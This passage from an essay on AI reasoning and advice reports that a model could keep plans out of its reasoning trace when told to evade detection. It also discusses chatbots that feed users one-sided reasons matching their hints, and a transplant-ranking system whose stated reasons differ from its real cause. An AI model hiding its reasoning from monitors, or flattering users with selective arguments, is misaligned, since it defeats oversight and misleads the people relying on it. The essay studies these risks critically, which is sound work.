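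These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasons from someone asking for advice. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence that it hid secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But if a model can keep a plan out of its trace when asked, we can't assume that its trace is complete the rest of the time. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

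### Does an adviser's motive matter?

Suppose one of Rick's aunts hates his father and would have advised Rick to expose him whatever the facts. She points out that Rick's mother is about to put her savings into his father's business. The aunt's hatred explains why she spoke, but it doesn't make her point false or irrelevant. Rick can check the fact and decide how much it matters. He can do the same with a chatbot's argument, whatever produced it.

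People also often give reasons that may not have produced their judgments. In *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer looks for arguments for a client. In one experiment, he and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Many participants said this was wrong because it risked birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, some dropped those reasons but still said it was wrong.

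Later critics replied that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so the reasons they gave may have been the real reasons for their judgments. Haidt also allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment, and that one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. Still, if people often justify their judgments afterwards, it would be unfair to dismiss a model's advice merely because the model might be doing the same.

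The cause still matters, though, because an adviser's motive affects which reasons Rick hears. The hostile aunt might mention the savings and leave out that his mother once asked him never to bring her such news. A chatbot that had guessed what Rick wanted could give him five true, relevant reasons for it and none against. He could examine each one on its merits and still reach the wrong conclusion.

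Readers seem poor at noticing this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read moral reasoning to which researchers had deliberately added errors. They missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error.

Rick therefore has some reason to care whether a chatbot's advice follows his hints. He could check this without a full account of its calculations by asking again, hinting at the opposite preference, and comparing the considerations in the two replies. This is easier with a chatbot than with an aunt, who would remember the first conversation.

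### Systems that act

Suppose a hospital uses a system to rank patients for a transplant, and no one reviews each decision. The system records that it put one patient first because her need was most urgent. It actually responded to the length of her medical notes, and the sickest patients usually have longer notes. Its rankings look sensible for months, until a very sick patient arrives from a clinic that keeps brief notes and the system puts him near the bottom.

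Judging whether urgency is a good reason would not have revealed this, because urgency is a good reason. If the system only gave advice, a bad cause behind its answer could do harm only through that advice, which a person could reject. Here the cause determines who gets the organ, and the stated reason has no effect. The hospital would need to know what the system responds to, which it could test by lengthening a patient's notes without changing the patient's condition.

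This argument is about reliability, so it would lose its force if the system always chose correctly. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make an objection that would apply even then. They compare weapons that select their own targets to a soldier who joins the army because he hates a certain group of people, but who obeys every rule and kills only those he may lawfully kill. Many people would still find something wrong with sending him to war, and Purves and colleagues think this is because he doesn't act for the right reasons. They argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, since it has no beliefs or desires and can't take anything to be a reason.

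The comparison is imperfect because the soldier has a bad motive, whereas Purves and colleagues think the machine has no motive at all, so they also need the case of a soldier who feels nothing about killing. Someone could reply that a commander who deploys the machine to protect civilians acts for good reasons, and that the machine is only his instrument. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough reduction in deaths might outweigh their objection. Families choosing between a careful machine and a compassionate but careless surgeon would probably choose the machine.

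Whether or not machines can have reasons of their own, the objection applies much more naturally to systems that act than to systems that only give arguments. A textbook has no motives, but that wrongs nobody as long as its arguments are sound. A chatbot that gives Rick an argument is in a similar position, because he is the one who will act, and he can do so for the right reason even if the chatbot had none.

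Many systems fall between these cases. A transplant coordinator might have to approve every ranking but have only thirty seconds for each. The system officially advises her, but she doesn't have time to look for what its explanation leaves out, so her approval does little to protect a patient whose notes are short.
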